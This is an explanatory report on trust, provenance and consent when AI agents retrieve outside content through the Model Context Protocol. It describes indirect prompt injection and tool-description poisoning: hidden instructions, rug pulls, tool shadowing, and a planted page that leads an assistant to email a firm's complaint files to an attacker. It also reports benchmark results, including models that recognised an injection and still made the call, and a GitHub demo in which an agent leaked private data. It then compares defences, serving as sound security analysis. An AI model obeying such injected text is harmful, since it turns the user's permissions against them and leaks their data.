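# Trust, provenance and consent for outside content that AI agents retrieve through tool protocols

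## How an agent gets outside content through a tool protocol

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file, look up this morning's news or send a message. An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a document archive or a mail account. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Much of what comes back is third-party content, meaning that neither the user nor the operator of the application wrote it. Because the agent acts on this content, it matters who produced it, what has happened to it since (its provenance) and who has agreed to its use.

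A tool protocol is a shared set of rules for these exchanges. Without one, somebody has to write a separate connector for every pairing of AI application and data source, so five applications and forty sources would need 200 connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research in this area, calls this the "M × N integration problem". Under a common protocol, each of the 45 parties implements the rules once. The survey treats the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the de facto standard. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced MCP in late 2024.

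Published adoption figures measure use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only indirectly. The project's announcement of its 28 July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build hosts and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 400 million a month, a fourfold increase during the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory where Claude users choose connections. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day, and both counts come from organizations with a stake in the protocol. The figures are good evidence that developers build with MCP on a large scale, but they don't reliably show how many agents use it to read strangers'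 documents.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the user has open, such as a chat assistant or a programming tool. It runs the model, connects to servers and decides which calls go ahead. For each server, the host creates a client, which handles messages to and from that server only. A server offers tools or documents. It may run on the user's computer or on the machines of an organisation the user has never dealt with.

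One design principle of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and sends each server only what a given call requires. This limits what a server can learn but not what it can tell the model. The protocol leaves the host to control what reaches the model, and its documentation states that MCP does not dictate how applications use their models or manage the context that servers provide.

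### An invented example

The following case is invented, including the device and the organisations. An analyst at a firm that advises hospitals on equipment asks an assistant whether the Orrin P3 infusion pump is safe, and wants it to email a one-page summary to a colleague. The assistant can use four servers.

| Server | Who runs it | What comes back | What goes out with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
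| Document store | The analyst's firm | Contracts, hospital complaints, internal test notes | A search phrase, which stays inside the firm |
| Licensed search | A medical publisher | Abstracts and excerpts from paid journals | A search phrase, to the publisher |
| Open web search | A search company | Pages and snippets that anyone may have written | A search phrase, to the search company |
| Mail | The firm's mail provider | Confirmation that the message left | The whole message, to any address |

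### One call from start to finish

The exchange with the publisher's server begins when the client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with its tools, along with fields that govern how long the client may cache the list. An entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_articles",
  "description": "Search our journals and return abstracts and excerpts.",
  "inputSchema": {
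    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` defines the arguments the tool accepts. The publisher wrote the `description` in ordinary prose. The host passes the entry to the model, which decides whether the tool suits the analyst's question based on little more than the name and that one sentence. A server may also attach annotations, which are metadata fields that describe how its own tool behaves.

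Suppose the model picks the tool. The client then sends a call:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_articles",
    "arguments": { "query": "Orrin P3 infusion pump adverse events" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "analyst-assistant", "version": "1.0"
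      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The outer form is JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling a procedure in another program. The `id` lets the client match each response to its request. The `_meta` block is there because the July revision made the protocol stateless. Before that, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, client and server opened with a handshake and could then refer to a session by an identifying number. The revision removed both. Each request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's supported features, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. A client can optionally send `server/discover` to learn a server's abilities in advance.

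Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the version and the capabilities are compulsory, and a server must reject a request that lacks either one. The client's name is only a recommendation. (The sample request in the project's release announcement contains the name and leaves out the two compulsory fields, so a strict server would refuse it.)

When a client sends a call over HTTP, it repeats the method and the tool's name in the headers. A gateway between the host and the server can then route or filter the call without reading the message body.

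The publisher's server runs the search and answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "2 articles. [1] Flow-rate errors in the Orrin P3 at low battery charge (2025). Excerpt: ..."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

A `resultType` of `complete` marks a finished answer. The server could instead have returned `input_required` with a question, such as which of two subscriptions to search under. The client would then ask the user and resend the call with the reply. If the request is well formed but the tool fails, the server also returns the error as text so that the model can correct its arguments and try again.

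The host adds the result to the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step, and the model chooses what to do next. Having seen a mention of flow-rate errors, it might search the firm's complaints for the same fault, look on the open web for a recall notice, or start drafting the email. Its choice depends partly on the publisher's text. Retrieved content influences an agent's actions even when nobody has tampered with anything, and the analyst needs an agent that can change course when it reads a recall notice.

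Now that the protocol is stateless, slightly more information passes through the model. When a server needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-written email, it returns a handle, a short string that identifies the stored item. The model then passes the handle back as an argument in the next call. The release announcement describes this as better than hiding state in the connection, because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

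After the model chooses a tool, the host can ask the user for approval before making the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in technical specifications marks advice that an implementer may set aside for good reason, rather than MUST, which marks an obligation. A host that sends every call without asking can therefore still conform. Gaire and colleagues report that current research regards this human check as the primary defence against the risks of agents, and often the only one.

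### Tools and resources

A server supplies content mainly through tools and resources. (It can also offer prompts, which are ready-made templates.) A resource is a piece of data, such as a file or a database schema, that the server lists under its own URI and the client fetches with `resources/read`. The specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model may discover and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation, as when it decides to search the store for complaints. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) describes resources as "application-driven", meaning that the host determines how they enter the context, for example by letting the analyst pick last year's test report from a menu.

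The distinction offers less protection than it might seem to. A host may include resources automatically when the model selects them. A tool result may also contain a link to a resource or embed the whole resource, so a search run by the model can bring in a document the user never picked. If a resource has an ordinary web address, the client may fetch it directly from the web. The content then comes from whoever runs that site, and the MCP server supplies only the address.

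### One context for every server

Servers are kept separate from one another, but their content comes together in the model's context. According to the Model Context Protocol's *client best practices*, the simplest hosts pass the tool definitions of every connected server to the model at the start of each conversation. With direct calls, every full result then enters the same context. By the time the assistant drafts the email, its context holds the operator's instructions, the analyst's request, the descriptions of all four servers' tools, some internal complaints, two journal excerpts and the web search results. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

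The same guidance describes two ways for a host to put less text into the model's context. In progressive discovery, the host gives the model a small search tool and loads a full tool definition only when the model requests it. In the guidance's illustration, this cuts the definitions from about 150,000 tokens to about 2,000. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short script that calls the tools from inside a sandbox (an isolated environment), and only the script's final output returns to the model. For example, a script could count this year's complaints about the pump without the model reading them.

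Both methods exist mainly to save tokens and time, and they help with trust only as a side effect. A model cannot judge whether a journal article is sound from a count of articles. To answer the analyst's question, it has to read the text, so the text enters its context. A script can also send content directly from one server to another without passing it through the model, and the guidance warns hosts to treat one server's results as untrusted input to the next.

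### Federated retrieval and the four questions

Retrieval of this kind is federated, meaning that several independently run servers contribute to one answer with no common authority over them. The analyst's assistant has no equivalent of the library that decides what goes into a catalogue of many publishers' works, how to describe each one and what to do about a mistake. The publisher and the search company might each offer a tool called `search`, because the specification recommends unique tool names only within a single server. It advises hosts that combine servers to add a prefix to tool names. The name a server gives for itself is unsuitable as that prefix, since two servers may report the same one. The protocol doesn't verify these names, and the specification advises against relying on them for security decisions.

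Other protocols connect agents to one another instead of to tools. Gaire and colleagues describe the best known of these, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), as a complement to MCP that operates at a level above it.

Because there is no common authority, the assistant or its developers face four questions about each piece of content. The first is who vouches for it. The publisher presumably vouches for its journals, but the search company vouches for very little of what it finds, and a page that reads like a regulator's notice may have been written by a rival pump maker.

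The content may also be incomplete or out of date. An excerpt may omit the sentence that limits its finding to one production batch, or a June safety notice may have replaced the one from March. Nothing in the result above would reveal either problem to the model.

Even if the publisher's excerpt is accurate, complete and up to date, the firm's licence may forbid sharing it outside the team. The model cannot detect this restriction unless the licence terms are included with the text or the host already has them.

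The last question is what the content may cause the agent to do. Everyone involved would want a recall notice to change the summary's conclusion, but only an attacker would want a web page to change who receives the summary. The loop has no built-in step for separating these two kinds of influence, because the model reads the notice and the page in the same way and can make any call the host permits after reading either.

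### Three kinds of consent

"Consent" covers three different things in this example, and MCP directly addresses only the user's consent. The November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), lists among its principles that users must explicitly consent to all data access and operations, and that hosts must obtain consent before exposing a user's data to a server. A July 2026 draft keeps the first of these principles word for word. The assistant seeks this kind of consent when it asks the analyst whether it may send the email.

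Only the publisher, as the content owner, can consent to the use of its content. The analyst can approve a search and a message but cannot widen the publisher's licence. Because the publisher is not present when the call happens, it has to agree beforehand, in a contract or in usage terms, which are a machine-readable statement of what others may do with the content.

The third kind of consent belongs to the people the content describes. A hospital's complaint in the document store might name the nurse who set the pump and give the patient's age and diagnosis. Neither of them takes part in the exchange. If they agreed to anything, it was probably to an internal investigation, not to a summary for an equipment adviser's colleague. Many legal systems allow an organisation to use personal data on grounds other than consent, so whether their consent is needed will sometimes depend on the law.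 A host that shows a clear prompt before every call could fully satisfy the first kind of consent and still breach the other two.

### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Indirect prompt injection is text in retrieved content that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker only has to put the text where the agent will find it, such as on a web page, in a shared document or in an email, without interacting with the agent directly.

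The weakness comes from models' ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. Prompt injection turns an agent against its own user, whereas a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the maker. Prompt injection does not work every time, since models vary from one run to the next, but an attacker can try many wordings on many pages.

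Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of abilities that lets an attacker steal data this way: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. The analyst's assistant has all three. The document store holds private data, the open web search brings in text that anyone may have written, and the mail server can send a message to any address. Suppose the web search returns a page about the Orrin P3 in which someone has hidden a request for AI assistants to attach the firm's complaint files to the next email and copy in one more recipient. If the model treats the request as part of its task, it fetches the files from the store and writes a call to the mail server. All the servers have worked as designed, and only the host's own checks can still prevent the theft.

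Removing the mail server would not make the assistant safe. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen information, and a search query goes to an outside company just as a message does. An injected instruction could make the model include a line from a complaint in its next query. This method is more limited than email, and the attacker would need some way to see the queries, but it is still possible. A single server can also supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could leak private data.

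According to Willison, vendors have promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers reported against their products, usually by blocking the route the data took out. This fix depends on one vendor controlling the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine servers themselves, and nobody designed the analyst's four servers as a unit, so no single vendor is in a position to see that this store, search and mailbox together create a vulnerability.

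The trifecta describes what an attacker needs to steal data, and an attacker with a different aim may need less. Someone who wants the analyst's colleague to believe that the pump is safe doesn't need the complaint files or an extra recipient. A convincing false article would be enough if the web search returns it and the model treats it as true.

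## Deciding which servers and tool descriptions to trust

Before a server can supply content, somebody has to connect it to the host. In the invented example, the firm's administrator probably set up the document store and the mail server, and the publisher may have sent a link with the subscription. Suppose the analyst now wants a fifth server, a free one that converts drug dosage units. They would look in a registry (a public catalogue of servers) or install a package a colleague mentioned. Each route gives some evidence about who runs the server, though usually less than the person connecting it assumes.

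### What each route proves about the operator

The official MCP registry ties a server's name to an account or a domain. To publish under a name that begins with `io.github.alice`, a person logs in to GitHub as alice. To publish under `com.example`, they show that they control example.com, for instance by adding a DNS record. The check establishes only that the publisher controlled that account or domain at the time, not that Alice is honest, that her code does what the entry claims, or that example.com belongs to the company the analyst has in mind. Someone who buys a domain one letter away from that company's real domain would pass the same check.

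Other registries may check less. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes registries that accept a server without verifying who is registering it. In its example, an attacker registers a server as `github-mcp-server`, logs every call and collects the tokens that give access to users' code repositories. It proposes reserving popular names and storing each server's public key in the registry, so that a client can check the server before connecting. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) applies the same idea to registries themselves. Each registry would publish a key and a list of the namespaces it has authority over, so a firm's software could accept packages under the firm's own name only from the firm's registry.

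A properly verified server name can later lead to a different destination. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed the meaning or destination of their entry while every identifier in it stayed the same, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so users who consult it can't see the text that the model will read. Popularity is a poor substitute for this evidence, because the number of stars a project had on GitHub showed almost no correlation with the number of security problems in its code.

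A package from npm or PyPI, the main public stores for JavaScript and Python code, comes from whoever controls the publishing account, who may not be the company in the package's name. When a server is offered only as a link, the evidence is the site's TLS certificate, which a browser also checks when it opens a secure page. The certificate confirms that the connection reaches the domain in the address, but a malicious domain can have a valid certificate too (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*).

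An administrator's list shows that someone with authority has decided which servers to trust. This is often the best evidence an employee has, but the administrator had only a registry entry, a package or a link to go on. Employees can also add a server without much of a decision, by copying a colleague's configuration file.

### Installing a local server means running its code

A local server is a program that the host starts on the user's computer and communicates with over standard input and output (the `stdio` transport). It usually has the user's access to files, the network and saved credentials. A malicious local server can therefore read the files with its own code, without manipulating the model.

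The best-known case is `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let assistants send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 had added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an attacker's address. Postmark said it had not published the package. The first fifteen versions had worked as advertised, so even a careful review of them would have found nothing wrong.

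In April 2026 another security company, OX Security, described the way MCP starts local servers as a critical and systemic vulnerability. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports that the company identified 14 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) affecting MCP products, including ways to run code remotely through `stdio`. A host starts a local server by executing a command, so if a web application lets a stranger fill in that command, the stranger can run any program on the application's machine. OX Security argues that the protocol's own development kits should prevent this, since otherwise every product built on them has to find and fix the same flaw. Anthropic regards the behaviour as expected, because `stdio` is meant to execute commands and the developers who use it have to control where those commands come from.

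Anthropic's argument is sound for the person who knowingly installs a local server, because no check in the protocol could make that program harmless. It is weaker for products in which the person supplying the command doesn't own the machine. The owner hasn't agreed to run a stranger's code, and the many separate flaws suggest that leaving security to each developer has worked poorly.

Connecting only to remote servers removes most, but not all, of this risk. Some hosts reach remote servers through a small local program called `mcp-remote`, and a version of it had a flaw (CVE-2025-6514) that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, includes that version.

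### Three attacks through tool descriptions

An operator who can't run code on the user's computer can still send text to the model through tool descriptions. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming three ways to abuse these descriptions: hidden instructions, rug pulls and tool shadowing.

The simplest attack hides instructions in a tool's description. The unit converter's description might correctly say that the tool converts milligrams to micrograms, then add that the assistant has to open a certain private file before any conversion, as an accuracy check. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, found that an effective description of this kind has a trigger (when to act), an action and a plausible reason. Much of the effect seems to come from the trigger. When they took attack texts written for tool results, which contain only an action,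 and moved them into descriptions, the success rate on one model was 0.1%, against 41.8% for descriptions written for the purpose. Their explanation is that a tool result is the last thing the model has read, whereas it read the description at the start, among many others, and without a trigger nothing prompts the model to act on it.

In a rug pull, the server offers a harmless description until the user approves it, then replaces it with a malicious one. The protocol allows descriptions to change, and there are good reasons to change them. The attack works because hosts tend to treat approval as permanent. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the main frameworks for building agents and found none that compared a new list of tools with the previous one. All of them fetched the list at most once per session, so a changed description would normally take effect the next time the user started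 the program.

In tool shadowing, one server's tool description changes how the model uses another server's tools. For example, the unit converter's description could include a rule that all email has to go through a relay address for security. When the analyst asks the assistant to send the summary to a colleague, the model applies the rule, and the firm's own mail server sends the message to the attacker. A malicious server can also exploit names alone by offering its own `send_email`, since a host that doesn't add prefixes to tool names may send the call there.

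The unit converter itself does not have to run in the relay, email rule or private file examples. Its description entered the context when the host connected, and from then on it can influence any call the model writes, including calls to servers the user has good reason to trust. This helps the attacker because a new, unknown tool would probably lack permission to read files or send mail, but the firm's own tools already have it. The attack is also hard to detect, since a monitor that watches only the converter would find nothing, and the log would show only that the user asked for an email and the mail server sent one.

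### How often the attacks succeed

Wang and colleagues built their benchmark on 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each of 1,348 test cases, they placed one poisoned description among a server's genuine ones, gave the model a harmless request and recorded the tool call it wrote. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered one detail of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked most often (46.7%). More capable models were often more vulnerable. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the success rate against it from 14.0% to 41.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

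All of those models are now old. In July 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 set-ups: 11 frameworks, and OpenAI's interface with no framework at all. Their design was stricter, since the tools really ran. They planted a secret in a folder, connected one honest server and one malicious one, and waited to see whether a call went out to the attacker's address or the secret arrived there. Of 9,215 scored runs, 22.9% were successes for the attacker. The differences between models were enormous:

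| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 scored runs (42%), citing the poisoned description each time, compared with 3% in the earlier benchmark. The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only ten times, but in four of those runs the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

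Low scores do not necessarily mean that a model is safe. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% here and 70.9% in MCPTox. The tests differ in their attacks and in what they count, and the later test did not measure how well each model completes the same tasks without poisoning, so a model that is bad at using tools would look safe. That might explain DeepSeek's low score, but it can't explain Opus's, given the refusals. The scenarios also came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Every model faced the same scenarios, so an attacker who adapts to one model would probably do better than these figures suggest.

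The overall rate of 22.9% also combines outcomes of different seriousness. The planted secret reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In about half of the successes, though, the model called a dummy tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real attacker would have built a working tool, so 2.8% understates the damage, while 22.9% probably overstates it.

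*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a related system, WebMCP, in which web pages offer tools to agents. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly called the malicious tool less often than their predecessors did when an attack relied on persuasive wording in a description. But both newer and older models called the tool nearly every time when the attack relied on weaknesses in the protocol.

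### Seven hosts compared

People use finished applications, which may add protections that a bare model lacks. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven applications in November 2025. They call these applications MCP clients, though the protocol's term is hosts. Each application connected to a malicious server with four poisoned tools. The first tried to get private files, the second tried to log the user's other tool calls, the third produced a disguised link, and the fourth tried to have a script downloaded and run. A "partial" result means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

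| Host | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

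Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, and the other two had only partial checks. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline could also hide stolen text, because users had to scroll sideways to see the full value of each argument, and users who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to do that.

Huang and colleagues' design doesn't really support their conclusion that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They describe the model as the same in every application except Gemini CLI, but their list of versions shows Cursor using several models at its default setting, Cline partly using a Grok model, and Langflow using Claude Opus 4. When attacks failed, it was often because the model refused. Each cell in the table also records only a single verdict, so it can't show how often an attack would work over many attempts.

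Shaikh and Montaruli reach nearly the opposite conclusion for frameworks. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of their twelve set-ups, and none contained a deliberate defence. The lowest rates were accidental. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios, and AG2 (4.6%) rarely completes the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The two studies are compatible, because a finished application can add dialogs and warnings that a framework leaves to the developer. On present evidence, most of the resistance comes from the model, and a good host can add some.

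It is much less clear how many real servers carry poisoned descriptions. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for openly malicious instructions and found none. According to Huang and colleagues, an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Differences between scanners could account for much of the gap. Kraishan's search used four text patterns that would miss anything disguised, and it produced no matches with which to check their accuracy. Published attacks of the obvious kind do seem rare in the official registry, but careless security is common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that about 7% of the scanned servers are exposed to the network without authentication.

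### Fixing a description and asking again when it changes

A host can defend against rug pulls with little computation. When the user approves a server, the host computes a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character is altered. Whenever the host fetches the tool list again, it recomputes the hashes. If one differs, the host withholds that tool, shows the user what has changed and asks for approval again. This requires no cooperation from the server and no extra model computation.

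None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does it. The maintainers of the MCP development kit rejected their report of the rug-pull problem, arguing that protection comes from the host's review of tool calls and can't come from a notification that the attacker controls. They are right about notifications, since a malicious server would not send one. But a host that keeps its own hashes can detect a change without a notification, and reviewing calls is a weak safeguard when the suspicious part of a call is outside the visible part of the dialog.

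Pinning tool descriptions stops rug pulls but doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, whether it hides an instruction or shadows another server's tool. It would also have missed `postmark-mcp`, where the change was in the code that sent the mail. To catch that change, the host would also have to pin the package's hash, which Kraishan recommends along with pinning the address of each remote server. Pinning also interrupts users when a description changes. More than a third of the servers with multiple versions in the registry had rewritten the description in their entry at least once, and if tool descriptions change at a similar rate, users will see many warnings about harmless changes and learn to dismiss them.

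A host could scan descriptions for suspicious wording before the first approval. Shaikh and Montaruli tried this with simple text rules, which caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The rules missed attacks written in another language or phrased as company policy. Such a scan makes hidden instructions and shadowing only somewhat harder to carry out.

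### Signed manifests and agent cards

A signed manifest is a list of a server's tools and their descriptions to which the publisher has attached a digital signature. The publisher signs with a private key, and the host checks the result with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key approved exactly this text and nobody has altered it since. (Signatures on the documents that a server returns work in a similar way and raise questions of their own.)

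The Agent2Agent protocol has an equivalent. An agent card is a file that lists an agent's name, its skills and the address where others can reach it. Since version 0.3, publishers have been able to sign their cards, but signing is optional. A valid signature shows that the card came from its publisher, but not that the agent has the listed skills or uses them honestly.

Signatures stop an outsider from inserting instructions into someone else's description, for instance by breaking into a registry or gateway, but they don't stop a malicious signer. The operator of a dishonest unit converter can validly sign a description that redirects email. Signatures also protect only partly against rug pulls. An intruder who takes over the server but not the key can't sign a new description, but the publisher can, so the host still needs to compare the new version with the one the user approved.

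The host has to get the public key from somewhere other than the website that serves the manifest, such as a registry or an administrator. Otherwise, anyone who controls the website can replace both the key and the manifest, and the signature adds little to the protection the TLS certificate already provides.

### Attested admission

Metere's proposal makes the administrator's decision explicit and has the host enforce it. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells a hardened agent gateway, and wanted the company's agent to use Google's mail and calendar servers without access to every tool they offer.

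In the scheme, a server publishes a small signed document at a fixed address. The document names the server and its publisher and gives the sensitivity of the data the server may handle, on a scale that starts at public. Before the first call, the host fetches the document and looks up the signing key in a list that the operator fixed in advance. It checks that the key is authorized to sign for the claimed level and that the signature is valid, then that the level is high enough for the task and that the document belongs to this address. If any step fails, the strict version of the product refuses the server and the open version gives a warning.

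Admitting a server doesn't permit the use of all its tools. The operator lists the permitted tools for each server, and the host blocks calls to any others before sending a message. Google publishes no signed document for Gmail, so the operator's own configuration takes its place and permits tools for searching, reading and drafting. The host would therefore block a request to delete every message, whatever led the model to make it. Metere reports that the system blocked every forged document and disguised tool name in testing, but the vendor was testing its own product.

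Admission keeps out servers that no trusted signer has approved, along with their tool descriptions. It would exclude the unit converter if the analyst had found it in a registry and it lacked that approval. Metere says the scheme doesn't stop a malicious server once the host has admitted it. The signed fields don't include tool descriptions, so a rug pull leaves the signature intact, and Metere treats changes after admission as a separate problem. The list of permitted tools is of limited help against poisoning because it governs only which tools the model can call, and a poisoned description can do harm without a call. To get the list's full benefit, a host would also have to keep the descriptions of unlisted tools out of the model's context.

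### Tracing which description influenced a call

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a defence that looks for the attack inside the model, because a poisoned tool leaves no trace in the log. It uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each new token draws on each earlier one. Its lead author, Zhiqiang Wang, also led the work on MCPTox.

MindGuard divides the context into the user's request and the separate tool descriptions. When the model writes a call, MindGuard adds up the attention that flowed to the call from each part, after filtering out tokens that attract attention whatever their content. In a normal call, most of the attention comes from the request and the called tool's description. In a poisoned call, a tool that the model isn't calling has an unusually strong influence, and the user's request has a weak one. If the unit converter's description strongly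 influences a call to the mail server, MindGuard flags the call and names the converter as the source.

In the team's tests, MindGuard detected poisoned calls with an average precision of 94–99% and identified the right source in 95–100% of cases, in under a second. It is the only one of these defences aimed directly at hidden instructions and shadowing by a server that the user has already accepted. It should also work after a rug pull, because it examines each call regardless of when the text changed. It does not cover calls to the poisoned tool itself. In the private-files attack that Huang and colleagues used, the stolen text left through an extra argument of the malicious tool, so MindGuard could flag the reading of the file but would leave the final call to ordinary permission checks.

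The larger obstacle is that a firm renting a model through a commercial interface normally can't see its attention scores, so either the model's provider would have to run the check or the firm would have to host an open model itself. Influence also doesn't prove wrongdoing, because honest descriptions sometimes refer to other tools. Six of the nine harmless descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner wrongly flagged did this, in most cases to point the model to a better choice.

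## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

A server can pass every check on its operator, code and tool descriptions and still deliver hostile text, because somebody else may have written that text. The search company in the invented example runs an honest service, but it does not control what authors put on the pages it returns. An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection by writing text anywhere an agent will later read it, without the malicious or compromised server that tool poisoning requires.

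The firm's own systems also contain places where outsiders can add text. Suppose hospitals report faults through a form on the firm's website, which anyone on the internet can fill in, and the form saves each report to the document store. The administrator has good reason to trust the program that runs the store, but some of the text in the store comes from people the firm doesn't know. The same is true of any mailbox that accepts messages from outside.

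### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that they therefore have no formal way to tell the two apart. Hosts do mark which parts of the context came from the operator, the user and the tools, but the model processes these markers as more tokens. Its training inclines it to give the operator's words more weight than a web page's, but nothing in the software enforces that ranking. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that a host can check a structured field such as a date against a fixed format but can't reliably screen free text this way.

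Even knowing the origin of every sentence would not be enough for a model to decide which instructions to follow, because users often want an agent to do what a document says. One task in the AgentDojo benchmark is to pay a bill stored in a text file, so the agent has to take the payee and the amount from the file. Another is to invite someone to a chat workspace using the address on her website. A model that ignored everything resembling an instruction in retrieved text would do badly at such tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. The model therefore has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can write a hostile instruction that appears to serve it.

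### A planted page, call by call

In the invented example, the person who hid a request for complaint files in a web page about the Orrin P3 has no account at the firm and may never have heard of it. The theft takes only three calls by the assistant:

| Call | What the server receives | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Web search for recalls of the pump | An ordinary query | The planted page enters the context |
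| Document store search for complaints | A permitted query from the analyst's account | The complaint files enter the context |
| Mail | A valid message with two recipients and an attachment | The files arrive at the attacker's address |

The model's plan changes after the first call. The planted passage might include a supposed requirement to send safety summaries and the original complaints to a second reviewer, which the model treats as part of its task. Even a careful observer wouldn't find the second call suspicious, since an honest assistant would search the complaints too. Each server receives only its own call, so the mail provider can't tell that the second recipient came from a web page.

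The attacker is using the analyst's permissions throughout. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority has tricked it into using that authority for them. Afterwards the assistant may truthfully report only that it has sent the summary. The analyst is most likely to notice the attack in the approval dialog for the mail call, if the host shows one and the second address is visible in it.

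### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 demonstration that follows the same pattern with a single server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, so they filed one containing instructions for an AI agent. When the account's owner asked Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leak included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

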